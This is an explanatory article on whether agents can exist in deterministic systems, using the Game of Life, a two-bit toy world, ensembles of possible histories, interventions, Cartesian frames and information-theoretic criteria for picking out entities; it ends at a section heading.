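# Whether Agents Can Exist in a Deterministic Physical System

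## The problem, and simple systems in which to study it

An agent is something that acts. People and animals are the usual examples; many researchers add bacteria, and some add robots or companies. In a deterministic system, the present state and a fixed law determine the next state, and therefore the whole future. Philosophers have long asked whether such a system can contain an agent, mostly in arguments about free will. The question takes a more practical form in artificial life, a field that studies life partly by simulating things that behave like it. Researchers watch small structures hold together, move about and seem to respond to their surroundings, all under laws the researchers wrote themselves. They want to know whether any of these structures is an agent, and what they would have to check to find out.

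### A dilemma about making things happen

*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) states the difficulty briefly. An agent has to be able to make something happen, as opposed to having things happen to it. If it can, then the laws of physics apparently leave something for the agent to determine. So either the laws do not determine everything, or there are no agents.

Biehl assumes that the laws determine everything and are the same everywhere, which seems to rule out agents. Yet a region of space with a human in it is usually far more dangerous than one without, even though both obey the same laws. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, quantifies a similar contrast. A whispered word carries about a billionth of a joule and can set millions of people moving toward another country, while pushing the same bodies there would take roughly 10⁹ to 10¹⁵ joules.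 These contrasts suggest that "agent" names a real difference between parts of the world, and that uniform laws must somehow produce this difference.

Barandiaran sorts the traditional responses into three. Dualists split reality into separate realms, which in practice means accepting that physical law is incomplete. Reductionists deny that agency properly exists. Emergentists, including Barandiaran, hold that everything consists of matter and that agency is nonetheless a real property of some of it. Emergence seems to avoid both dualism and reductionism, but a lot depends on how strong it is. Strong emergentists say that a whole can change its parts beyond anything the parts do to one another. Barandiaran concedes that this leaves either an incomplete account in terms of the parts or two full sets of causes for each event. An incomplete account of the parts is the same as Biehl's "the laws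 do not determine everything". So anyone who wants agents in a fully lawful system needs a sense of "acting" that adds nothing to what the law already determines.

### Cellular automata and the Game of Life

Biehl looks for a sense in which agents can exist in a deterministic system by setting real physics aside and studying toy universes. Biehl worries that in a rich setting, one can easily imagine an account of agents that only seems compatible with the laws. In a small formal system, every notion has to come from the system itself, even one as basic as energy. If agents turn out to need energy, the definition of an agent will have to include it. The search would fail from the start if the chosen system were unsuitable, which Biehl regards as an open question.

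In *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*, Biehl, Ikegami and Polani explain what it would mean for such a system to contain an agent. If an accurate model of the whole biosphere, including sunlight, were run from the right starting state, the run would contain things that correspond to living organisms. The task is to specify mathematically which parts of the run these are. A complete run, from the first step to the last, is called a trajectory. A different starting state generally gives a different trajectory, which one can read as an alternative history of the same world.

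The toy universes that researchers use most are cellular automata. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* defines one by a grid of cells, a finite set of states for each cell, a neighbourhood for each cell, and a rule that determines a cell's next state from the states in its neighbourhood. In one example, each student in a row wears a hat in the next class if exactly one of the two students beside them wears a hat now. If only the middle student wears a hat at first, an intricate pattern spreads along the row over the following classes, even though each student looks only at the students in the adjacent seats.

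The best-known cellular automaton is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway introduced in 1970. Its cells lie on a square grid, each one alive or dead, and each has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. All cells update together:

- A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive.
- A live cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive.
- Any other live cell dies, and any other dead cell stays dead.

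A glider is a pattern of five live cells in a three-by-three square on an otherwise empty grid. One cell is in the middle of the top row, one is at the right end of the middle row, and three fill the bottom row. At the next step, two of these cells die, three survive and two dead cells come alive, which leaves five live cells in a different arrangement. After four steps the original shape is back, one cell further down and one cell to the right. If nothing is in its way, the glider repeats this cycle and crosses the grid.

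The rule contains nothing about gliders. One could write out the value of every cell at every step without using the word, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes much the same point about all the structures that enthusiasts have catalogued in the Game of Life. Hardly anyone would call a glider an agent, but it is useful to study because it has some of the features that make agents hard to locate: it is made of parts, it moves, and it appears in some trajectories and not in others.

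### Why chance in the law does not help

A natural reaction is to blame determinism and suppose that a little randomness would solve the problem. In *Quantum Mechanics, Free Will and "The Game of Life"*, the science writer Horgan remarks that conventional cellular automata lack the randomness, or "wiggle room", that might allow for choices.

Biehl's setting, the Markov chain, is broad enough to test the idea. A Markov chain is a system in which the present state alone determines the probability of each possible next state. Its law is a table of these probabilities, p(x′|x), one for each pair of a present state x and a next state x′. The law is deterministic if some function f gives the next state, so that p(x′|x) is 1 when x′ = f(x) and 0 otherwise. The Game of Life on a finite grid is a deterministic Markov chain.

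The simplest chain with real chance in it is a single cell that keeps its value with probability 0.9 and flips with probability 0.1. The cell's present state does not settle its future, but no state of the cell can change these probabilities, because they are fixed by the chain's definition. The same is true of a chain with a million cells. A pattern in such a chain is a set of fixed values for some chosen cells at some chosen times. Given any pattern, the transition table and the probabilities of the starting states already imply how probable everything else in the system is, and the pattern can't change that. If the law changes over time, those changes are part of the definition too. Biehl's dilemma therefore covers laws "whether in any way stochastically or not".

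Conditional entropy gives a measure of what chance leaves open. For two variables X and Y it is

H(Y|X) = −Σ p(x, y) log₂ p(y|x),

the uncertainty in bits that remains about Y, on average, for someone who knows X. For the flipping cell, the next state given the present one has a conditional entropy of about 0.47 bits. For any deterministic law the corresponding figure is zero, provided that X is the present state of the whole system. The proviso matters. Knowledge of only a part of a deterministic system can leave plenty of uncertainty about what comes next.

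Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, give another reason not to look for agency in randomness. They observe that we tend to speak of actions where we cannot see or follow the mechanism, and not where we can, as with sunrises. If unpredictability were all that made an event an action, a truly random event would be the purest action, because nothing else in the universe would help to predict it. They consider this wrong, and leave it to other parts of the definition of an agent to exclude such events. A useful entity should not consist of independent accidents, and independent accidents seldom serve a goal. They hesitate even here, because a random number generator can be useful.

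### What would count as an agent

Biehl's working definition of an agent is an entity that exists inside a strictly larger system and that acts, perceives and pursues goals. "Strictly larger" means that the system always contains something besides the agent for as long as the agent exists. A definition of "entity" must therefore cover every agent, and it will normally also cover many things that do not act, perceive and pursue goals, such as soap bubbles.

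The definition adapts a stricter one by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009). *Defining Agency* starts from the rough idea of an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to its own goals or norms, in an environment, and draws three conditions from that idea.

To be an individual, a system must separate itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a pen make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If an agent's unity depended on an observer in this way, the observer's own unity would depend on another observer, and so on without end.

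Interactional asymmetry requires that the system be an active source of what passes between it and the environment. Barandiaran and colleagues reject two simple ways of defining this. They don't define the agent as the side that supplies the energy, because the wind supplies nearly all the energy for a bird's glide. They also don't define it as the side whose changes statistically precede and predict the other's, because by that measure diving off a cliff differs from falling off it only for a split second at the start. They settle for the idea that an agent can at times change the conditions under which it and the environment affect each other, as a diver does by using their legs to go from standing to falling.

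Normativity requires that a system be able to succeed or fail at something by its own standard. A bacterium meets this requirement because it can fail to find food and die as a result, unlike a planet, which cannot fail to follow the law of gravity.

Their verdicts on five cases show how the conditions come apart.

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
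| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if the cell benefits | no |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | yes | no | yes | no |
| Bacterium swimming toward food to feed its metabolism | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The verdicts are sensible, but it is not obvious how to apply the conditions to a toy universe. Asymmetry is the hardest to apply. Barandiaran and colleagues express it with two equations for how agent and environment change each other, and a third for how the agent changes a parameter p in the first two. In a cellular automaton the law never changes; only the cell values do. So p would have to be a cell value too, and "the agent alters p" would mean only that some cells influence others, which the environment's cells also do all the time. Barandiaran and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that some constraints,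 such as the diver's relation to the cliff edge, do not reduce to ordinary variables. That may be true of divers, but it is hard to see how it could be true of a finite automaton, whose complete state is just a list of cell values.

The two definitions also differ on goals. Barandiaran and colleagues require the norm to come from the system's own organisation, not from a designer's purposes. Biehl's working definition allows any goals, and the thesis does not formally define what it means to have a goal.

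### A world of two bits

To have both a candidate and an environment, a system needs at least two parts. Let M and E be two bits, each 0 or 1, with M as the candidate agent and E as its environment. The law is

M′ = M XOR E, E′ = M,

where the prime marks the value at the next step and XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. In words, the environment copies the candidate, while the candidate keeps its value if the environment is 0 and flips if the environment is 1. There are four states and so four transitions:

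| Present state (M, E) | Next state (M′, E′) |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

The state (0, 0) never changes. The other three states form a cycle, from (1, 0) to (1, 1) to (0, 1) and back to (1, 0). Every state has exactly one successor and one predecessor, so the present state determines both the past and the future.

The letters follow a standard model, the perception-action loop, in which an agent's memory M and an environment E are two processes that influence each other at each step. Two descriptions of the bits fit the table exactly. In the first, M senses whether E is 1, reacts by flipping, and affects E, which always takes on M's last value. In the second, the table has four rows with one outcome each, which leaves nothing for M to do.

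Conditional entropy shows why they can coexist. Given both bits, no uncertainty remains about the next state. Given M alone, none remains about E′. But given E alone, a full bit of uncertainty remains about E′ if the four states are equally likely. So someone who can see only the environment can't predict its next state, even though the state of the whole system determines it.

To judge whether M, or a glider, is an agent, we have to answer some questions before others. We first have to decide which histories are possible and how probable each one is, because most of the available tests depend on something like the "equally likely" assumption in the last paragraph. If the only possible history starts at (0, 0), M stays at 0 forever and there is nothing to compare it with. Next we have to identify the entity. Biehl, like Barandiaran and colleagues, puts individuality before action, because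 an action has to belong to something. In the two-bit system we did this by simply naming one bit M, but in the Game of Life we have to specify which cells at which times make up the glider and which belong to its environment.

The judge can test whether an entity acts, and work out what it perceives, only after identifying the entity. The judge looks for goals after that, since on Biehl's view an entity has goals if its actions are in some sense directed at them. Biehl's tests compare what an entity does in one history with what it, or something very like it, does in another. But a deterministic system that starts once has only one history, so the judge still has to say whether the others are real enough to support a verdict.

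## Fixing which histories count as possible

If the judge knows both the law of a deterministic system and its exact starting state, only one history is possible. This is the worst position from which to look for agents, because the judge has no other history to compare it with.

### Why one history is not enough

Biehl proves that in any deterministic system there is a function that takes the starting values and returns the values of everything else. If the starting state has probability 1, so does the trajectory that follows from it, and every other trajectory has probability 0.

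Take any event in such a system, such as a certain cell being alive at step 12 or a glider crossing the middle of the grid. Either it happens in the one trajectory or it doesn't, so its probability is 1 or 0. That is enough to make every entropy vanish. The entropy of a variable X is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A value with probability 1 adds nothing to the entropy sum because the logarithm of 1 is 0, and a value with probability 0 adds nothing by convention. Conditional entropies are also 0 because there is no uncertainty even before conditioning.

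For the same reason, no part of the system makes any other part more probable. In the two-bit system, E always takes M's previous value. If the judge knows that the system starts at (1, 0), then E′ is 1 with probability 1, and learning that M is 1 cannot raise that probability. The probabilities therefore do not reflect the copying, even though it is still part of the law.

If only one history is possible, the tests fail. Biehl proposes to recognise entities as patterns in which every part makes every other part more probable, and proves that the strength of this effect is at most −(n − 1) log p for a pattern with probability p divided into n parts. When p is 1 this limit is 0, so a glider that is certain to occur can't qualify as an entity, however well its cells hold together. Biehl and Polani count something as an action only if there is a second trajectory, also with positive probability,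 in which an entity in the same environment acts differently. They define perceptions by sorting possible environments according to their effects on the entity, and with one history there is only one environment to sort at each step. Tests that use interventions need a second run in which somebody has changed something.

One could find a glider in a single history by searching for its shape, but only because someone has already decided that the shape is one thing. The search also wouldn't show whether the glider does anything.

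So the judge needs an ensemble, which is a set of trajectories to treat as possible, with a probability for each. The variation between trajectories can come from uncertainty about the starting state, randomness in the physical laws, interventions, or simply assuming that the agent has options.

### Varying the starting state

The least intrusive way to get more histories is to keep the law and change the starting state, which fits the usual philosophical understanding of laws. *Laws of Physics* (2023) explains that laws support counterfactuals, statements of the form "if A were the case, B would be the case", and that general truths that aren't laws do not. For example, all the coins in someone's pocket may be silver, but a copper coin put there would not turn silver. The rule of the Game of Life, by contrast, determines what would follow from every state of the grid, including states that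 nobody has ever run.

The law does not determine the probabilities of the starting states. Biehl treats them as a separate choice, similar to a boundary condition. A common choice is to make all starting states equally likely. In a deterministic system, the probability of a pattern is then the number of trajectories that contain it divided by the number of starting states.

In the two-bit system, which has a resting state (0, 0) and a cycle of three states, much depends on which histories count as possible. H(M′|E) is the uncertainty about the candidate's next value for someone who knows only the environment's present value. Biehl and Polani show that when agent and environment are two fixed variables, as they are here, this quantity is above zero exactly when the agent performs what they count as an action.

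If all four states are equally likely, M is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of E. M keeps its value when E = 0 and flips when E = 1. In both cases M′ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so H(M′|E) is 1 bit.

Now suppose that only the three cycle states are possible, with probability 1/3 each. E is 0 only in (1, 0), so an observer who sees E = 0 knows that M′ will be 1. E is 1 in the other two, and M′ is 0 after (1, 1) and 1 after (0, 1), so an observer who sees E = 1 has one bit of uncertainty about M′. This happens two-thirds of the time, so the average uncertainty is 2/3 of a bit. If the judge knows the starting state, the uncertainty is 0.

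| Possible starting states | M′ when E = 0 | M′ when E = 1 | Uncertainty about M′ given E |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four, equally likely | 0 or 1, evenly | 0 or 1, evenly | 1 bit |
| The three cycle states, equally likely | certainly 1 | 0 or 1, evenly | 2/3 bit |
| One known state | certain | certain | 0 bits |

The law is the same in every row, but the judge could get any figure from 1 bit down to 0 by giving (0, 0) a weight between 1/4 and 1 and splitting the rest evenly among the cycle states. A verdict that M acts, or fails to act, means little unless the judge also states the weights and, ideally, a reason for them.

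One possible reason to include several histories is that the judge does not know how the system started and spreads the probability accordingly. But M would then stop being an agent as soon as someone told the judge the starting state, although nothing about M would have changed. Biehl and Polani suggest a way to make the ignorance depend less on the judge. They are interested in what an observer inside the system, as part of the environment, could predict. If the environment is in the same state in two histories, such an observer cannot tell them apart. In the two-bit system, E = 1 is compatible with both values of M, and E cannot store any further record. This seems to be a fact about the system rather than the judge. But it only matters if both histories are in the ensemble, so the judge still needs another reason to include them.

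Symmetry is another possible reason for choosing particular weights. If nothing favours one state over another, all states get the same weight. Two judges who follow this principle will at least agree, provided they describe the system in the same way and apply the principle at the same step. In the two-bit system, every state has exactly one predecessor, so equal weights at the start remain equal at every later step. In the Game of Life, many different states lead to an empty grid and some states have no predecessor, so equal weights at step 0 become very unequal by step 1. Assuming equal weights at step 0 is therefore different from assuming them at step 100, and symmetry gives no reason to prefer either assumption.

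The judge could also weight each state by how much of the time the system spends in it. This requires only one history and no subjective judgement, but the result still depends on the starting state. If the two-bit system starts anywhere on the cycle, it spends a third of its time in each cycle state, which gives 2/3 of a bit. If it starts at (0, 0), it stays there, which gives 0. Long-run frequencies also give most weight to the states a system settles into. Every deterministic system with finitely many states eventually repeats itself, and a crowded Game of Life grid usually ends as scattered still and blinking patterns. The weights would come almost entirely from those patterns rather than from the more active period before them.

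A subtler problem with this reading is that the alternatives to what M does now are things M does at other times. They can show that M does not always respond to E = 1 in the same way, but it is less clear that they show M could have done something else on this occasion.

### Two aquariums

Nobody can rerun the universe from a different starting state. Biehl still offers a reason to think that living things could have been different or elsewhere, and it relies only on things found within a single history.

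Two identical aquariums, each with a different fish, follow the same laws of physics. Those laws therefore allow what either fish does to happen in the other aquarium too. So there seems to be a possible history in which the fish on the left is at the corresponding place in the right-hand aquarium. Because we have no access to the other histories, Biehl concludes only that such variation is "quite plausible" for real organisms.

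The argument is good evidence that the laws do not tie a particular fish to a particular tank, but it yields no probabilities. For the swapped arrangement to come about lawfully, the events that put each fish in its tank must also be different, all the way back to the start of the system. Someone who insists that only the actual starting state is possible can therefore fully accept the symmetry of the laws and still deny that the fish could have been swapped.

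We also need to be able to identify "the same place" in two histories. *If Metrical Structure Were Not Dynamical* (2015) points out that physicists can usually evaluate a counterfactual by changing the initial conditions, because most theories have a fixed background against which to compare the two cases. This method fails in general relativity, which has no such background because the geometry of space and time depends on the matter in it. Cellular automata don't have this problem because their grid is the same in every history, so each cell in one history can be matched to the same cell in another.

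### Putting chance in the law

If the law involves chance, even a known starting state has many possible futures, and the judge doesn't have to invent a distribution over starting states. Suppose M′ in the two-bit system also flips at random with probability 0.1 at every step. Starting from (0, 0), the uncertainty about M′ given E is about 0.47 bits instead of 0.

All of those 0.47 bits are uncertainty about the random flip, and the earlier objection applies, because being unpredictable does not make the flip something that M does. More usefully, the random flips also occasionally move the system between (0, 0) and the cycle, so over a long time it visits all four states equally often, wherever it started. H(M′|E) then settles at 1 bit, even if a flip happens only once in a million steps on average, although settling takes much longer in that case.

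A small amount of noise determines the weights that the deterministic law left open. The free energy principle, a theory of how things persist in noisy surroundings, takes its probabilities from a steady-state distribution of this kind. In the one-in-a-million case, almost none of the final bit comes from uncertainty about the flips, since someone who knew both M and E would have only about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty about M′. Nearly all the variation comes from differences in the present state, as it did without noise.

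Adding noise replaces the deterministic law with a different one, so we can't use the result to determine whether agents can exist under a deterministic law. Without noise, the figure is 2/3 of a bit or 0, depending on the starting state.

Chance also complicates the comparison between two histories, because a list of trajectories with their probabilities does not determine whether the random flips would have come out the same way if M had been different. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) puts the actual and the counterfactual world in one probability space, so whoever builds the model has to specify how much the two share. In one example, a patient has a 90% chance of surviving with a working healthcare system. This consists of a 60% chance of surviving both with that system and with a collapsed one, and a 30% chance of surviving only with the working system. Someone who actually survived with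 the working system would then have had a 0.6/0.9, or two-thirds, chance of surviving the collapse. That figure depends on the assumption that the patient has the same underlying health in both worlds.

### Intervening on a running system

An intervention sets a variable, overriding the value the law would have produced. The judge can run the system from a known state, run it again with one cell changed, and compare the two runs. Experimenters normally use this method to find out what affects what. It distinguishes influence from correlation, which can arise when two things have a common cause.

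From every starting state of the two-bit system, an intervention that changes M also changes E′, and one that changes E also changes M′ but not E′. The three ensembles in the table differ in how predictable M is, but these effects are the same in all three. Some causal models of agents are based on such comparisons, specifically on whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different consequences.

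LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) applied the method on a large scale in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*. They used elementary cellular automata, rows of two-valued cells in which a rule updates each cell from its own value and those of its two neighbours. Their row had 210 cells and closed into a ring. Ten adjacent cells were the candidate agent and followed one rule, while the other 200 were the environment and followed another. The researchers drew 2,000 pairs of rules at random and ran each pair from 16 random starting states.

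After 64 steps, the researchers used a fair coin to decide whether to flip one cell. They flipped each of the ten inner cells in turn, as well as the five environment cells nearest each end of the candidate, and followed the effects for 32 steps. Since the rules are deterministic, the coin is the only source of uncertainty once the run starts. If the flip changes a cell's later state, that state carries one bit of information about the coin; otherwise it carries none.

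They combined the results into a few scores:

- Outward influence is the average share of environment cells that differ after a flip inside the candidate, counting only cells that the effect has had time to reach.
- Inward influence is the same measure for flips in the environment.
- Retention is the share of the candidate's cells that still differ in the last 16 steps after an inner flip, while the researchers hold the environment to its undisturbed course.
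- Coupling is retention multiplied by the sum of outward and inward influence, so it lies between 0 and 2.

Coupling was above zero for 1,625 of the 2,000 pairs and zero for the other 375. Influence was mainly outward in 725 pairs and mainly inward in 900. Coupling was mostly very weak, with a mean of 0.023 and a median of 0.004.

This result does not show that there are 1,625 agents. When the whole ring follows the rule from the example of the students and their hats, coupling is 0.123, more than five times the mean, even though the ten cells differ from the rest only because the researchers drew a boundary around them. A separate experiment by LuValle and colleagues shows the difference between influence and agency more clearly. They simulated two controllers with the same error rates in sensing, memory and action. One tried to match a random signal and the other did the opposite. Both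 had a coupling of 0.758, but the first matched the signal in 78.8% of trials and the second in 21.2%, so causal influence is not sufficient for this kind of regulation. The researchers also prove that if the signal is unpredictable and has no other route to the outcome, a controller must pass on some information at every stage to beat chance, which makes causal influence necessary.

The judge must still choose an ensemble when using the coin, because the scores are averages over random starting states. The scores also depend on when the flip happens. For one pair of rules (45 inside, 2 outside), coupling fell from 0.044 for flips at the start to 0.015 for flips after 512 steps, although the rules and starting states were the same. The method also needs care when the law involves chance. LuValle and colleagues give the example of an output that equals the coin XOR an independent fair random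 bit. The output carries no information about the coin, but flipping the coin while holding the random bit fixed always changes the output.

A more basic worry is that an intervention can put the system in a state that the law could never have produced from the system's earlier states. Suppose the two-bit system is at rest at (0, 0) and someone changes M to 1. The new state, (1, 0), is an ordinary one, but its only predecessor is (0, 1), and any lawful history that passes through (1, 0) has been cycling from the beginning. A system at rest could not have reached that state by itself, so the intervention creates a history with a break in it.

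In the Game of Life, some states have no lawful past. A lone live cell dies at the next step, so a grid with one live cell and an empty grid both become empty. A finite grid has finitely many states, each with one successor, so if two states share a successor, at least one state must have no predecessor. Such a state is called a Garden of Eden, and *Cultivating the Garden of Eden* (2022) gives the theorem that extends the argument to an infinite grid. The theorem, which Moore and Myhill proved in 1963, is that every state has a predecessor exactly when no two states that differ in only finitely many cells have the same successor.

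A judge might try to allow only interventions that lead to reachable states, but these can be hard to identify. An orphan is a finite pattern that cannot appear in any state that has a predecessor. Salo and Törmä's *Structure and computability of preimages in the Game of Life* (2023) shows that recognising orphans is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large patterns. *Gardens of Eden in the Game of Life* (2019) proves that an algorithm can always determine whether a state with finitely many live cells has a predecessor, but not that it can do so quickly.

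Having a predecessor may not be enough to make a pattern possible either. *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?* (2022) proves that some patterns can appear after k steps but never after k + 1, where k can grow exponentially with the pattern's area. An intervention could create such a pattern long after the last step at which the law allows it. The paper also answers a question of Conway's by finding a still pattern whose only predecessor is itself, apart from some fading debris at a distance. Someone could place this pattern on the grid by hand, but it could not have formed from anything else.

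A Garden of Eden is acceptable as a starting state, since a starting state needs no predecessor. It becomes a problem when the judge says that an entity halfway through a history could have done otherwise, and the only evidence is a state that could not have arisen by then.

### Assuming the options

The judge can also skip the search for a source of variation and simply stipulate that the agent has options. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, give this approach a precise form. A Cartesian frame over a set of possible worlds W consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of possible states of the environment, and a function that assigns a world in W to each combination of the two:

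· : A × E → W.

One can write a frame as a matrix with a row for each option and a column for each state of the environment. In one example, a driver chooses between a seaside road and a highway on a day that may be rainy, cloudy or sunny, so the matrix has two rows and three columns. Each entry is the outcome of taking one of the roads in one kind of weather.

The two-bit system also fits this form. Let the agent choose the starting value of M, let the environment supply the starting value of E, and let a world be a whole trajectory:

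| | E = 0 | E = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **M = 0** | stays at (0, 0) | cycles from (0, 1) |
| **M = 1** | cycles from (1, 0) | cycles from (1, 1) |

By choosing 1, the agent can guarantee that the system never comes to rest. It can't guarantee rest, because that also requires E to be 0. With the matrix, the judge can work out such powers exactly, without probabilities. The judge can also use it to consider the same system at different levels of detail or combine several agents into one, which is what Garrabrant and colleagues mainly use it for.

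But using a frame means assuming what the judge wanted to find out. Garrabrant and colleagues say openly that free choice among actions is their most fundamental building block. A frame can reveal little about where that freedom is, because every frame has a dual, formed by exchanging its rows and columns. In the dual of the matrix above, E is the agent and can also guarantee that the system never rests, so nothing in the matrix favours M over E.

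The one-history result also applies to Cartesian frames. Garrabrant and colleagues treat two options as the same if they lead to the same world in every state of the environment. If the law and the starting state leave only one possible world, every entry in the frame's matrix is that world. The rows, which represent the agent's options, are then identical and count as a single option.

Garrabrant later developed finite factored sets, which describe a set of possibilities as a combination of separate factors. The AXRP podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021) presents them as a way to model how things depend on one another without starting from agency or belief. For example, each of the four states of the two-bit system combines a value for M with a value for E. This removes the assumption of free choice, but someone still has to specify the four possible states.

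## Picking out the entity as a pattern in space and time

Once the judge has an ensemble, the judge then identifies which part of each history is the candidate. Much formal work on agents does this by giving the agent its own variable, as we did in the two-bit system. This method doesn't work for a glider, and it probably doesn't work for a fish.

### Why a fixed set of variables will not do

Biehl argues from what known agents do. A definition of "entity" has to cover every agent, so it must be wrong if it makes it impossible for any entity to do something that some agents do. The definition only has to allow such behavior, not require it of every entity.

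Biehl applies the argument to three features of gliders that living things seem to share. Gliders have parts across space and from one step to the next. They move, and we still speak of the same glider when it occupies none of its original cells. Their paths, and whether they form at all, differ between trajectories.

In their thought experiment about a model of the biosphere, Biehl and colleagues had listed much the same features, which they called metabolism (an organism replaces its molecules), motility (it moves around) and counterfactual variation (it could have been somewhere else).

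A set of variables can have the first two features. Each cell at each step is a separate variable, so a set can follow a glider along its whole path by containing, for example, one cell at step 1 and its neighbour at step 2. But the judge has to use the same set for every trajectory in the ensemble. In a trajectory where the glider starts elsewhere, those cells contain debris or nothing, and the judge would still have to identify them as the glider.

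Biehl therefore represents an entity by a pattern, which specifies both a set of cells and their values. This means a pattern can occur in some trajectories and not in others. Two patterns can differ in extent (which cells they occupy) or only in value. Biehl shows two gliders that occupy the same cells at one step but have different values in two of those cells.

Representing the agent as a variable M causes no problem in the perception-action loop, because every possible value of M counts as the agent in some state. But hardly anyone would say that every combination of values in a glider's cells is a glider in some state.

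The argument depends mostly on the third feature, but the example of the two aquariums is almost the only support for that feature in real organisms. If only one history is possible, a set of cells and a pattern pick out the same thing, and the objection to sets no longer applies.

Whether an entity moves can also depend on how the cells are named. Renaming them at every step could make a glider always occupy the "same" cells. Biehl accepts this for a single entity. But no renaming can keep two possible entities still if they share a cell at one step and only one of them then leaves it.

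Six binary variables allow 728 patterns, since each variable can be 0, 1 or left open, and at least one must be fixed. The judge could count every pattern as an entity, a view philosophers call unrestricted composition. Half a glider together with half of a distant block would then be as much an entity as a whole glider. To avoid this, the judge needs a criterion that selects an entity-set, the set of patterns that count as entities. Biehl and Polani keep this choice separate from their definitions of action and perception, so a judge who rejects one criterion can replace it and keep the definitions.

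### Beer's closed network of processes

Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist, finds the boundary of a glider by working out which events keep it going. The idea comes from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who described a living cell as a network of processes that keeps producing itself, a property they called autopoiesis.

*Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, 2024) sets out the whole network of processes for a glider. A process is one application of the Game of Life rule to a three-by-three square of cells, which brings the middle cell to life, kills it, keeps it alive or keeps it dead. The resulting cell is then part of the squares that the next processes use. For a glider on an empty grid, these dependencies form a loop, so the glider's processes supply the conditions for one another.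 The glider also includes a layer of dead cells around its live ones, because what happens to the live cells depends on them.

A glider near other objects is harder to describe, because some of the nine cells in a square may belong to something else. Beer and colleagues handle this with "partial" processes, which leave those cells unspecified. The resulting network has 352 processes and 5,912 links. Thirty-two of the processes receive links but send none, so they are not part of the closed network. They belong to cells that the glider sheds as it moves. An algorithm can recover the glider's shape from the list of dependencies alone, much like assembling a jigsaw puzzle. It finds two shapes, each in four directions and two mirror images, for a total of sixteen arrangements.

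This approach doesn't require probabilities, so the judge's choice of weights can't change the result. It also determines exactly when a glider ends. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014) had already divided possible disturbances into those that destroy a glider and those that do not. Beer and colleagues count the disturbances of each kind in a region of 78 cells, made up of the glider and two layers of surroundings. About 1.44 × 10¹⁷ ways of filling this region have a glider in the middle, but only about 1.83 × 10¹⁴ of them, or one in 786, still have one at the next step.

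The approach can't always track entities through collisions. Biehl, Ikegami and Polani (2017), in *Specific and Complete Local Integration of Patterns in Bayesian Networks*, illustrate the difficulty with a different automaton, a single row of cells in which two gliders meet and one leaves. The two may have made a third, or one may have absorbed the other and changed its appearance. Closure can't decide between these if it breaks down during the collision and a closed network forms again afterwards. Biehl reports that Beer recognised the problem. Solving it would require deciding how to treat cases where closure lapses for a while or one closed network turns into another. Biehl suspects that this is why Beer never gave a general definition of which structures are entities. Beer's analysis also begins with a glider that people had already picked out.

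Methods that look for structures one step at a time have a similar gap. They can highlight every glider at every step, but they don't identify which structure at the next step continues each one. Biehl makes the same criticism of Markov blankets, at least as the neuroscientist Karl Friston formulated them in 2013.

### Patterns whose parts make each other more probable

Biehl's solution is to evaluate a pattern across all its time steps at once and require every part to make every other part more probable. Half a soap bubble lasts only a split second, so when one half is present, the other nearly always is too. A monkey's leg makes the rest of a monkey much more probable but hardly raises the probability of a tree trunk. The same holds over time, since a tree at one moment makes a tree in the same place a moment later more probable.

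To make this exact, let x be a pattern and let π be a partition of it, meaning a division into parts x₁, …, xₙ that do not overlap and leave nothing out. The specific local integration of x with respect to π is

SLI(x, π) = log₂ [ p(x) / (p(x₁) × … × p(xₙ)) ].

The product in the denominator is the probability that x would have if its parts were independent. The score is positive if the parts occur together more often than independent parts would, zero if they occur together equally often, and negative if they do so less often. The score is also the number of bits by which an optimal code for the whole pattern is shorter than separate codes for its parts.

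One partition is not enough. Take a glider and a block so far away that the two are independent, and treat them as one pattern. A cut through the middle of the glider gives a high score, but a cut between the glider and the block gives zero. Biehl therefore uses the lowest score. The complete local integration of x is

CLI(x) = min SLI(x, π), over all partitions π into two or more parts,

and x is an entity if CLI(x) is greater than 0.

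A test for entities must also check cuts into more than two parts, because one of these can give zero even when every cut into two parts gives a positive score. Suppose there are 32 equally likely cases. Three events all occur in 4 of them, exactly two occur in 9 (3 for each pair), exactly one occurs in 18 (6 for each event), and none occurs in 1. Each event then has probability 1/2, and each pair occurs together in 7 cases. If a pair were independent of the third event, all three would occur in 3.5 cases. They occur in 4, so every cut into two parts gives a positive score. But three independent events, each with probability 1/2, would also occur together in 4 of 32 cases, so the cut into three parts gives zero and the pattern is not an entity.

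Among patterns with the same probability and number of parts, the score is highest when no part ever occurs without the whole. Patterns that occur either whole or with exactly one part missing can score below zero.

Unlike Beer's criterion, this one depends on the ensemble. No pattern scores above zero if only one history is possible, and two judges who weight the starting states differently may find different entities under the same law. But once the weights are fixed, a pattern that is an entity in one trajectory is an entity in every trajectory where it occurs, whatever surrounds it.

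Biehl and colleagues also reach these patterns by dividing a whole trajectory into parts that are as independent as possible. They score every partition of the trajectory and discard any that could be divided further without raising its score. They prove that each part of a remaining partition is either a single variable or an entity, and that every entity is a part of at least one remaining partition. This is a second reason to study these patterns, but it doesn't rule any of them out. To show that an entity appears, the proof uses the partition in which that entity is one part and every other variable is its own part, which is rarely a natural way to divide a trajectory.

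### Two bits that never change

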